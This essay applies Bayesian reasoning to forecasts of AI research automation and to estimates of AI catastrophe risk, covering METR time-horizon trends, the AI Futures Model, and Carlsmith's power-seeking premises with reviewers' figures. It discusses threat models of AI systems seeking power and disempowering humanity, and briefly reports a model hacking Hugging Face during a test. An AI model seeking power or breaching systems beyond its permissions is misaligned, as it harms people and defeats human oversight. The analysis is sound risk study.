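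In April, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to early data and testing it on later data. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a single growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

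In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

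These figures count against a straight line with no break. Unfortunately, at least three other shapes can explain them:

- *One bend.* The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and then stayed steady. Anthropic's late-2025 speed-up could be the same change, caused by training reasoning models, arriving later.
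- *A jump and a bend.* dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matches METR's data well.
- *Continuing acceleration.* Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes how better AI could speed up research, which would produce better AI sooner. If this compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

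Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the growth rate. That leaves all three shapes above: an unbroken line, a line with one bend, and continuing acceleration. Suppose a forecaster weights them equally, and the new evidence is ten times as probable under either of the last two as under the first. The weights become about 5%, 48% and 48%. The forecaster can nearly discard the unbroken line but has learned nothing about which of the other two to use.

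A single change in the trend's slope moves the forecast date substantially. Under Moss's linear curve, the time horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032, 81 months after October 2025. If METR's speed-up applied equally to time horizons and then stayed constant, those 81 months would shrink in proportion.

| Growth after October 2025 | Months to a 125-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 81 | July 2032 |
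| 1.4 times the old rate | 58 | August 2030 |
| 1.9 times | 43 | Spring 2029 |
| 3 times | 27 | January 2028 |

The line with one bend, rising at 1.9 times the old rate, reaches the threshold before Moss's quadratic curve does. A forecaster may therefore need to move the date by years without knowing whether growth will keep accelerating. Soon after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

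Outsiders cannot calculate a likelihood for much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to update instead on METR's conclusion, which already includes its researchers' judgment about those interpretations.

It is also unclear how far the trend carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag by five doublings, or about 22 months on Moss's linear curve. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October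 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

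The longer tasks should allow a sharper test. Using the same normal approximation, a one-month time horizon before 2028 has about a 1% probability under Moss's linear curve and 62% under his quadratic. Reaching it by then would favour the quadratic by about 70 to 1, and missing it would favour the linear curve by about 2.6 to 1. Moss's intervals are too narrow, so the true ratios are probably less extreme. A line that steepened once in late 2025 could also reach a one-month horizon before 2028. To distinguish it from the quadratic, forecasters would need to measure whether the doubling time keeps shrinking after the bend.

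## Simulation forecasts whose inputs are judgments

To predict when AI research will be automated, a forecaster needs more than the date on which AI systems will reach a given time horizon. The forecaster also has to estimate how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace programmers, how much replacing them would speed up research, and how fast computing power will grow. There are few data on these questions, so modellers who simulate AI progress rely on judgment to choose many of their input distributions.

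### A prior in another form

Without a likelihood to update the draws, a simulation's distribution of dates is a transformed prior, because the equations only convert a prior over the inputs into a prior over dates. The choice of inputs may be based on data, but it is often based on opinion. One input to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is the amount of text a human judge needs to tell a model's writing from an expert's. Its default 80% interval, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (short pieces of text), comes from an internal poll. Partly on the basis of surveys of researchers, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that automating AI research would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

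A forecast can give a wide range of dates and still leave out reasonable views. The width also depends on whether the modeller treats the inputs as independent. Suppose eight inputs each contribute a standard deviation of one year to the date. If they are independent, the date has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 years. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction, the standard deviation can be as high as eight years.

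Revising the inputs can also change a forecast substantially. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which is separate from his work on semi-informative priors, forecast AGI in 2040 with his settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating those inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

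### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, from which Kwa derived his own, has 33 parameters by his count. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values have an empirical basis and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The model measures progress by effective compute, the amount of computation needed to match a system's capability using present-day training methods. Effective compute grows when developers use more computing power or find better algorithms.

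The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company building AGI. The model estimates when this will arrive by converting METR's time-horizon trend from calendar time into effective compute, then extending it to the time horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Later stages simulate how AI takes over choosing and interpreting experiments, and whether progress then accelerates all the way to superintelligence.

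The extrapolation depends on a parameter d, the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes an amount τ of progress, the second takes dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. For n doublings the total is

**τ(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)**

With d = 1, every doubling is equally hard and the time horizon grows exponentially. With d below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of τ/(1 − d) in progress, so the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The table shows the progress needed to get from a 15-minute time horizon to each of three possible requirements, in multiples of τ. A working year is counted as 2,000 hours.

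| Time horizon required | d = 0.85 | d = 0.92 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| 3 years | 6.0 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| 125 years | 6.4 | 10.1 | 19.9 |

In Kwa's note for METR, changing only d gives dates from 2028 to 2049. That range is wider than you would expect from these multiples alone, because growth in computing power slows in the model and later doublings take longer.

The effect of d also depends on the other inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, used a requirement of three years, while his colleague Eli Lifland used about 125. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to d = 1 moved the forecast for the Automated Coder only from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months, the forecast was 2030.

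### Why growth might be faster than exponential

Lifland gives two arguments for a d below 1 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The first is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite effective compute, the time horizon has to reach infinity at some point, which an exponential curve never does.

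His second argument is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge.

One objection to the first argument is that errors accumulate. If a system has a small constant probability ε of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it completes a t-hour task with probability e^(−εt). Its 80% time horizon is 0.22/ε hours, which is finite for any ε above zero and grows exponentially if ε halves at regular intervals.

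Lifland considers a related case, human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. They could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability 87%. This works only if the attempts are independent and the programmers can tell which one succeeded.

Both of Lifland's arguments are strongest for extremely long tasks and apply much less to tasks that take between an hour and a month, where the next few years of progress will probably fall. Lifland once estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what curve his answers implied. His estimates suggested that the formula speeds up too early, but he kept it because he found no equally simple curve that matched them better. He settled on a median d of 0.92, partly because values like 0.7 fit the past badly.

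### Criticism of the earlier model

The group had used the same formula in the timelines model behind AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. That version gave 45% of the weight to faster-than-exponential growth and fixed d at 0.9 in the runs with that growth. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal argued that the model lacked strong conceptual or empirical support, that many other curves fit the same data, and that people should not base life decisions on it.

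As titotal points out, if d is 0.9 and the first doubling takes five months, the formula makes the time horizon infinite after 5/0.1 = 50 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The authors reply that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve to the right. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the first doubling would take 18 years and the time horizon would become infinite after 181 years. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the prior has to link the two inputs, because varying one alone tests combinations that the authors reject.

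titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past poorly. It even implied that AI had once slowed AI research down. The authors traced this to a bug. As a median, they thought AI was already multiplying the speed of research by 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Halfway between the two, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the amounts above 1, which gives 1.87.

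Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Combined with a few changes of the group's own and others that another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the fix moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group denies that this makes the original model bad, since 30% is still substantial and the alternative to modelling is intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building such models, but it took a comparison of the output with the past to expose the bug, which no number of extra simulation runs would have done.

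The December 2025 model gives later dates again. With Lifland's median inputs, the delay is about five years. About two of those years come from weaker effects of AI on research before the superhuman coder. New parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on the computing power available for experiments each add about one year. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

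### Adjustments outside the model

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He adjusted this to mid-2032 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad he had. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030.

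Adjusting for unknown mistakes is sensible, especially after the earlier bugs, but it adds another prior, over the ways the model could be wrong. This prior is not in the code, so testing all 33 parameters would not show how robust the mid-2032 forecast is. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists the reasons for the adjustment but gives no formula for recalculating the date if a reader disagrees with one of them.

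### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily and that did not depend on time horizons. His has two equations:

**S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

**f = 1/(1 + e^(−v(ln(CS) − ln E)))**

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of growth. C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%. The constants α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder software progress becomes as it advances. The second equation makes f an S-shaped function of effective compute, CS. f reaches 50% when CS equals E, and v sets how steeply f rises.

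Each uncertain input has a triangular distribution, whose density rises linearly from zero at a lower limit to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at an upper limit. For 1/v, the limits are 1.5 and 4.2. Getting from 50% to 99% automation means multiplying effective compute by 99 raised to the power 1/v, which is about 1,000 at the lower limit and 240 million at the upper limit.

Kwa's note gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation, in one place the middle of the year and in another the end. Kwa tested one input at a time by fixing its value and drawing the others from their distributions. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, but a β of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034, and it reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. The balance between labour and computing power mattered little because both grow quickly in the model.

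These tests still depend on the distributions. If the triangle for 1/v peaks midway between its limits, values above 3.6 have a probability of 10%. With a flat distribution between the same limits, that probability is 22%. With a triangle from 2.1 to 4.2, the range that the researcher David Rein prefers, it is 16%. All three distributions give values above 4.2 a probability of zero.

Kwa concludes, with some good evidence, that the findings of the AI Futures Model are "fairly robust to simplifications". He removed faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, complete automation and the separate treatment of research skill, and the forecast date stayed in the early 2030s, even though several of these changes should have delayed it. He also let computing power substitute more easily for labour, which pushed the date earlier.

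The two models are not independent, though. Kwa took some of his guesses from other timeline models, and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. Their milestones also differ. Most importantly, he replaced the uncertainty about d with an initial growth rate for software efficiency of five times a year and a limited range for v, which does not resolve that uncertainty. The early-2030s date therefore holds under different equations, but only with similar inputs.

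Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to estimate the probability of a stall or a deliberate slowdown, which the simulation does not provide.

### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

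Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait from 48 months to 33 under the formula for d, with d at 0.92 and a 15-minute start. The faster doubling accounts for 13 of the 15 months removed. METR's data are direct evidence about the doubling time, while the new requirement is a judgment about what an Automated Coder needs. The update gives no likelihood for either change, so readers cannot check whether the forecasters changed their inputs by the right amount.

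In its next update, in mid-2026, the AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs and people disagree strongly about d. It added two other ways to locate the milestone. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which got the most weight, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, with doubling time T:

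**months to Automated Coder = T × log₂((final uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for present uplift, 20 for final uplift and five months for the doubling time. With these inputs, the formula gives 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures from the update.

| Change | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
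| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Final uplift of 32, the median in the full model | 25 |

The choice of finishing line affects the forecast less here than it did for time horizons with d near 1. The estimate of present uplift affects it a great deal, and people who work with AI every day still disagree about that estimate. Better measurements could reduce this uncertainty, but no measurement made today can show how long a task an Automated Coder must handle.

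Each forecaster combined the three methods using weights, as with a hyperprior over several models. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group tried not to look at results while setting the inputs, but admits that it may have favoured its existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift inputs.

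The group also compares events with the dated predictions in AI 2027 and estimates that progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. This comparison is closer to a test against data, although the estimate depends on which predictions the group counts and how it averages them.

### Reweighting stored runs

A reader who prefers other input distributions can sometimes reuse the existing runs instead of running the simulation again. If the modeller has stored the inputs and result of every run, the reader can weight each run by the density of its inputs under the new distributions divided by their density under the old ones. Analysts use the same importance weighting on posterior draws. The weighted medians and probabilities estimate what the simulation would have produced with the new distributions.

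In the mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, reweighted the model's runs by their results. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If those two dates were the only constraints, runs that reached an Automated Coder before 2030 would get a weight of 0.86 (60/70), those that reached it between the dates about 1, and those after 2035 about 2. He used the reweighted runs to forecast a later milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

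In an invented example, a modeller stores 1,000 runs with a first doubling time of five months. Half require a time horizon of one year and half require a horizon of 125 years, whatever the value of d. A sceptic wants to put more probability on exponential growth.

| d | Modeller's share | Sceptic's share | Weight per run | Wait, 1-year requirement | Wait, 125-year requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
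| 0.85 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 | 29 months | 32 months |
| 0.92 | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 41 months | 51 months |
| 1 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 65 months | 100 months |

An Automated Coder arrives within four years in all the runs with d = 0.85 and half of those with d = 0.92. The modeller's probability of this is therefore 25% + 25% = 50%, while the sceptic's is 10% + 15% = 25%. The sceptic's weights also raise the average wait from 51 months to 66. Because these weights are uneven, the 1,000 runs are about as informative as 600 equally weighted ones.

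A one-at-a-time test around the central value of d would make the requirement look unimportant. Raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 adds only 9 months to the wait if d is held at its central value of 0.92, but 35 months if d = 1.

Variance-based indices, or Sobol indices, avoid this by averaging over all the runs. To get an input's first-order index, the modeller takes the average result at each value of the input and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance. In the example, the index is 81% for d and 11% for the requirement, and the remaining 8% comes from the interaction between them. Under the sceptic's distribution, the figures are 68%, 24% and 8%. The requirement's share more than doubles, even though the judgment about the requirement is unchanged. The indices divide up the variance produced by one set of input distributions, so a modeller who reports them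 has still tested only one prior.

Reweighting cannot give weight to values that no run used, such as a d of 1.05, and it cannot test different equations.

A simulation can, however, include a likelihood. Multiplying each run's weight by the probability of a new measurement, given that run's inputs, turns the transformed prior into a posterior. In the invented example, the time horizon doubles 2.7 times in the first year if d is 0.85 and 2.4 times if d is 1, which is exponential growth. A single measurement at that point, as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 and exactly on the faster curve, would favour 0.85 over 1 by only 1.07 to 1. After two years the curves are three doublings apart, and a similar measurement would favour 0.85 by about 200 to 1. But if that measurement fell exactly on the curve for 0.92, the AI Futures Project's median, it would still favour 0.92 over 1 by less than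 2 to 1.

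## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Many estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are single percentages with no model behind them, so a reader can't change their inputs one at a time, as with a simulation. For these estimates, the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much the prior still matters after any given amount of evidence.

### Evidence that drives people apart

Taking logarithms of the odds formula turns its multiplication into addition:

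**log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio**

People who agree on the likelihood ratio shift their log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between their log-odds does not change. Likewise, an update leaves the upper bound of a density ratio class at k times its lower bound.

Suppose one person starts with a 1% probability of an AI catastrophe and another with 50%, and both see evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is 9%. The second person's go from 1:1 to 10:1, which is 91%. They are now 82 percentage points apart instead of 49, although their odds still differ by a factor of 99. Evidence of this strength produces almost the widest gap possible for this pair. Much stronger evidence would bring them closer again. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, they would be at 91% and 99.9%.

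The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider gap among real forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, so the two groups' odds differ by a factor of 208.

If both groups accepted evidence that favoured a catastrophe by ten to one, their estimates would become 71% and 1.2%. Raising both above 90% would take evidence of about 7,500 to 1, but evidence of only 25 to 1 against a catastrophe would bring both down to 1% or less. Reassuring evidence could therefore be much weaker than alarming evidence and still end the practical disagreement.

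Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against an AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe by 2070 and places 2% of that risk before 2027. Surviving until 2027 has a probability of 98% if a catastrophe is coming by 2070 and 100% if it is not, so survival lowers the estimate only to 9.8%. Even if the forecaster had placed a fifth of the risk before 2027, the estimate would fall only to 8.2%. Most people who worry about AI worry about systems more capable than today's, so they expected to survive this long.

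Intermediate events could help settle a disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but only if the two sides gave those events different probabilities beforehand. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article, describes an earlier exercise in which superforecasters and AI experts agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk.

People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Someone who thinks such an incident is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming would raise a 10% probability of catastrophe to 25%. Someone else may think visible early failures are a little more common in a world that learns from them in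 time to avoid catastrophe. With a ratio of 0.8, that person would lower a 1% probability to 0.8%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking a single probability into parts at least shows where people disagree. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that can plan and understand how to gain power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

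In 2021 he gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. This product is a lower bound because it excludes catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for which he would have added a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the first premise's probability to 100% gives only 7.9%, so faster AI progress can push the product above 10% only if it also changes the probabilities of later premises.

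The table shows his 2021 figures and how they change if the log-odds of every premise rise or fall by 0.5, which would move a probability of 50% to 62% or 38%. The last column gives the combined May 2023 forecasts of a group of superforecasters.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Half a unit lower | Half a unit higher | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 53% | 75% | 80% |
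| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 29% | 52% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 53% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 29% | 52% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 92% | 97% | 40% |
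| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.5%** | **13%** | **0.2%** |

Modest doubts about each premise therefore produce a ninefold range in the product. When the log-odds of a premise with probability p shift slightly, the percentage change in the product is proportional to 1 − p, so shifts in the least probable premises change it most. Raising the log-odds of the third premise by half a unit lifts the product from 5.1% to 6.7%, while the same shift in the last premise lifts it only to 5.2%.

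Carlsmith got a wider range, from about 1% to about 40%, when he used low and high values for the premises. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He presents the figures to communicate his best guesses and make disagreement more productive.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The twelve overall estimates range from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, by Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose timeline forecasts were among the shorter ones, gave 65% and 30%. Six of the twelve reviewers gave 2% or less, and the other six gave 3.5% or more.

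Thorstad's figure is low mostly because he gave 0.1% to the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and 0.5% to the fifth, about humanity losing power. Replacing those two answers with Carlsmith's 40% for each raises Thorstad's product to 0.7%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from Thorstad's lower probabilities for the incentives to build such systems and for trillion-dollar damage.

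The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% in their forecast and 21% in his. But their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems but would almost certainly stop them before they took over. Part of the gap is ethical, because the last premise is about how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. But if the superforecasters had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, their product for the last three would still be only 0.5%.

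Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower numbers. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and superforecasters have less of a track record on such distant questions. He had also expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. This last reason is sound Bayesian practice, since a result he already expected should change his estimate little. He accepts that the lower numbers should still move him a bit, because he would have raised his estimate if the superforecasters had given higher ones.

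### Whether multiplying favours low answers

Multiplying conditional probabilities works even if the premises depend on each other. The product is exact if each probability is estimated as though the earlier premises were true, but it is hard to imagine that they are and adjust each estimate properly.

Suppose AI is either hard to control, in which case each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, or easy to control, in which case each has a 20% chance. A forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. Each premise then has a 50% probability on its own, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six premises are true is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.2⁶, or 13%. A forecaster who correctly conditioned each premise on the earlier ones being true would give 50% to the first, 68% to the second, 76% to the third and about 80% to each of the others, because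 each true premise makes it more likely that AI is hard to control.

Carlsmith also says that people may be biased against giving any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises would lower the overall probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% cannot get above about 53% with six premises, however strong the arguments for them.

Critics say that multiplying probabilities across six premises commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares used three steps instead of six, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. Lifland objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, although avoiding catastrophe requires the world to reach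 a state where no developer deploys a system that could.

Using fewer premises can also mislead, since it may hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is a weak check because he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions.

People who estimate the probability of catastrophe both directly and premise by premise tend to give higher direct estimates. The superforecasters directly estimated a 1% chance that all six premises are true, five times the product in the table. In a survey of 42 people for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an AI forecasting contest, the average direct estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if someone builds AGI, was 23.2%. Multiplying the average answers to the six premises gave 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who called themselves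 experts at least to some degree, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

These comparisons probably overstate the bias, because they multiply group averages or medians. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities and then averaging the results gives 11.2%, but averaging the probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%. The second figure is lower because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. Breaking the question into steps probably lowers people's estimates, but by much less than the reviewers' estimates differ from one another.

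### Bates's argument that the risk dissolves

Bates used his survey to argue that most estimates of AI risk are too high. His method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six premises, he picked one respondent's answer at random. He then multiplied the six answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times.

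About half of the combinations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. A low probability for one premise keeps the whole product low, because the other probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Bates therefore thinks we probably live in a low-risk world. His best single estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which is the average of the log-odds converted back to a probability.

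The pattern is real, but it does not lower the probability of a catastrophe. The example below has six independent premises whose probabilities are uncertain but average 60%. In the second row, each probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and in the third, 20% or 100%.

| Probability of each premise | Mean of the product | Median of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 30% or 90% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
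| 20% or 100% | 4.7% | 0.8% |

The median falls as the uncertainty grows, but a few combinations with very high risk keep the mean where it was. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the general rule is

**E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + cov(x, y)**

where E is the mean and the covariance is zero if x and y are independent. If the premises tend to be high or low together, as with Carlsmith's reviewers, wider uncertainty raises the mean.

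When the risk of a single yes-or-no event is uncertain, the probability of the event is the mean of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29% should accept the same bets on the event as someone who is sure it is 15%. Bates uses the median, which is suitable for judging whether the risk is more likely than not to be below some level, but not for estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

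*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows this with an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the program Analytica. Users enter a probability for each premise, and the model can put a distribution around each probability by assuming that its log-odds are normally distributed. The model can match the width of that distribution to the spread of the reviewers' answers or vary the width.

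With Carlsmith's figures as the starting point, widening the distributions lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but lowers the mean only slightly. The mean falls because the model fixes each premise's median, and the mean of such a distribution moves towards 50% as it widens. Carlsmith gives four of his six premises probabilities above 50%, so their means go down.

The article also explains why the method works for the Fermi paradox. The probability that the galaxy contains no other detectable civilisation depends on how often the estimated number of civilisations falls below one. More uncertainty about the factors makes very small estimates more common, which raises the probability that we are alone.

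The apparent fall in risk also depends on how the question is framed. If survival needed six things to go right, each with an average probability of 60%, the mean chance of survival would be 4.7% and the mean risk 95.3%. With the spread in the second row of the table, the median chance of survival would be 2.0% and the median risk 98%, so the same uncertainty would make the risk look higher.

The low-risk worlds in Bates's analysis also combine answers from different people, and many of these combinations match no respondent's views. He admits that the method is very fragile if the answers are correlated.

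Bates's distribution is more useful for deciding what to study, since a wide distribution suggests that new information could change the estimate a lot. In his results, whether a misbehaving AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity was one of the best questions for telling low-risk combinations from high-risk ones, so he recommends more research on it.

### Combining the estimates of several people

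The mean is harder to justify when the aim is to combine different people's opinions. The table shows the results of three pooling rules for the products from the nine reviewers who answered every premise, first with all nine and then without the lowest or the highest product.

| Pooling rule | All nine | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.2% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
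| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

The *mean* is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the reviewers is right but doesn't know which. It works like the equal mixture of first-trial probabilities in a hyperprior. For a rare event, it depends heavily on the highest estimates.

The median limits the influence of extreme answers, which helps when some may be careless or based on a misreading. But multiplying the median answers to each premise can give a different result from multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then taking the median. For the nine reviewers, the first method gives 9.6%, almost three times the result of the second. This may explain why the Analytica article reports a reviewer median of 9.15%.

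One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that pooling before or after an update gives the same answer, if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. For the pair who start at 1% and 50%, it gives 9% before the update and, after evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten to one, 50% in either order. With the ordinary mean, pooling first gives 77% and pooling afterwards gives 50%. The ordinary mean gives 77% in both orders if the evidence also changes the weights on the two people, as it does in a hyperprior. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one estimate close to zero can dominate the result. Thorstad's answer alone cuts it from 5.2% to 1.3%.

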